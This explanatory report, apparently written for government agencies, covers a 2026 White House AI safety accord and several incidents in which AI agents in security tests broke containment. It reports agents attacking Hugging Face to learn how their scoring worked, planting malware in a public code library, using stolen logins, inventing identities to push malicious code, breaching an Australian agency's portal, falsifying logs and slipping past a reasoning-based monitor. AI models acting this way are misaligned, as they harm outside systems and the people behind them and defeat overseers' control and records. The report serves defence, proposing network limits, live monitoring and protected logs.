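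The vetting would be of limited use to an agency even if the results were public, because the benchmark measures how well a model can attack. A model that attacks well enough to count as "covered" can still invent studies or write bad patches.

### Auditing dates under the White House Accord

The heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control: technical controls on the models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. One purpose of the controls is to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

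The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on these:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
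| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to review compliance |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor had reached any conclusion. The commitments are also voluntary and create no legal duty, though Trump called the accord morally binding.

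The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft, which offers agencies its MDASH tool for finding vulnerabilities, is not among them. An agency using a model from one of the six could learn from a published audit whether the supplier's controls work, but it would still have to check its own permissions, network settings and staff procedures.

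### How models got out of their tests

Containment failed several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI tested how well its agents could exploit known software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

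The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, wrote on 24 July that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the solution to the test. METR later reviewed about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts and concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring software worked. METR's account rests on much better evidence, though its staff had to use unreliable AI agents to analyse so much text. The account also leaves out the agents' later break-in at OpenAI.

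In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened during exercises built by the same outside company. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

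Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This suggests such behaviour is rare across the company's work, but most of those runs probably gave the model no chance to reach an outside system. The search also relied partly on Claude to review the suspicious transcripts, and an earlier automated search had missed the fourth incident.

A British government test produced a much higher rate. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. An agent tried to add malicious code to a public project and invented several identities to persuade the maintainer, who refused to accept it.

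AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not break out of a closed environment. But the assumption that they would use the internet only to download tools was wrong. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

An agent can also break into a system when its task has nothing to do with hacking. In June, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

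OpenAI first emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it until the next day. A government agency can therefore be the victim of another organisation's badly contained agent and not find out for months.

### What the investigators thought had gone wrong

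Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It now blames two faults in the models as well as the open connection. The first is biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that a system is real. The second is recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing a task despite possible harm.

Experiments provide the best support for the new explanation. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and made it clearer that the environment was real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

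Anthropic is assessing its own product here, and METR is now investigating the same incidents. However, the revised account is less flattering to Anthropic than the first. Anthropic also admits that its tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and that it has not found a single root cause in the training.

Impossible tasks contributed to several cases. Many of OpenAI's agents started looking for ways to cheat after receiving tasks that could not be solved as intended. Some of AISI's instructions misled the agent into thinking it had to go beyond the exercise to succeed. Better instructions would not have prevented every case, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had all the information they needed.

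Newer models do better, though the problem remains. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Before the action, those models' output always correctly described the environment as simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to the real world.

### Pointing an agent at a government network

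In all these cases, the models ran without some of the safeguards that public versions have. The Australian Signals Directorate and AISI both stress this, and Anthropic considers similar behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. This is less reassuring for agencies than for the public. Vetted defenders get Mythos because it can do work that Fable's safeguards would block, so their version may be closer to the one tested.

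An agency's network also connects to other organisations' systems, so a scan of one department might reach a contractor's server or a database that several agencies share. Opus 4.7 treated a company as a legitimate target because it could reach the company's system and the name matched. An agency therefore has to list the systems an agent may touch and block the rest at the network level, so that the block works however the agent interprets its instructions.

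An agency should also let the agent report that it found nothing, and count this as a valid result. A program may not have the kind of flaw the agent is looking for, and telling the agent to continue until it finds one would then set it another impossible task. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abandon its exercise.

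Agents need monitoring while they work. AISI discovered its incident through general security monitoring and is now building controls that can block an unauthorised action as it happens. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. A different monitor, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the environment as simulated on the basis of that reasoning. Monitors should therefore check the agent's actions as well as its explanations.

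Agencies also need to protect their logs from tampering by agents. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. An agency can reduce this risk by recording commands and network traffic on a separate system that the agent cannot reach.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving an agent only the permissions it needs, requiring human approval for high-impact actions, and starting with low-risk tasks before allowing more autonomy. These limits slow an agent and may prevent it from finding flaws that only a realistic attack would reveal. For a first scan, an agency can avoid much of the danger by giving the model a copy of the code on a network with no outside connection. The agency can then decide whether the remaining questions justify a test on live systems.

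### Measuring the agency's own error rate

Even a well-contained agent may do poor work, so an agency should measure the quality of the agent's finished work on the actual task, using the instructions staff will use.

The agency's procedures matter as much as the model. Suppose the agency plants 50 flaws in its code to compare two models, and has enough staff to check 300 reports a month.

| Illustrative result | Model A | Model B |
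|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 45 | 40 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 100 |
| Total reports | 1,045 | 140 |
| Reports checked in a month | 300 | 140 |
| Planted flaws confirmed in a month | About 13 | 40 |

Model A is better at finding flaws and would probably score higher on a capability test. But if reviewers pick its reports at random, they confirm only about 13 of the planted flaws in the first month, while they can confirm all 40 that Model B found because its list is shorter. Model A would be the better choice if the agency had more reviewers or a reliable way to filter the reports.

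Likewise, a model that finds more side effects in health records is of little use if staff never read the true reports among thousands of false ones. The agency has to run the trial with its usual staff, deadlines and software, and repeat it when any of these changes substantially.
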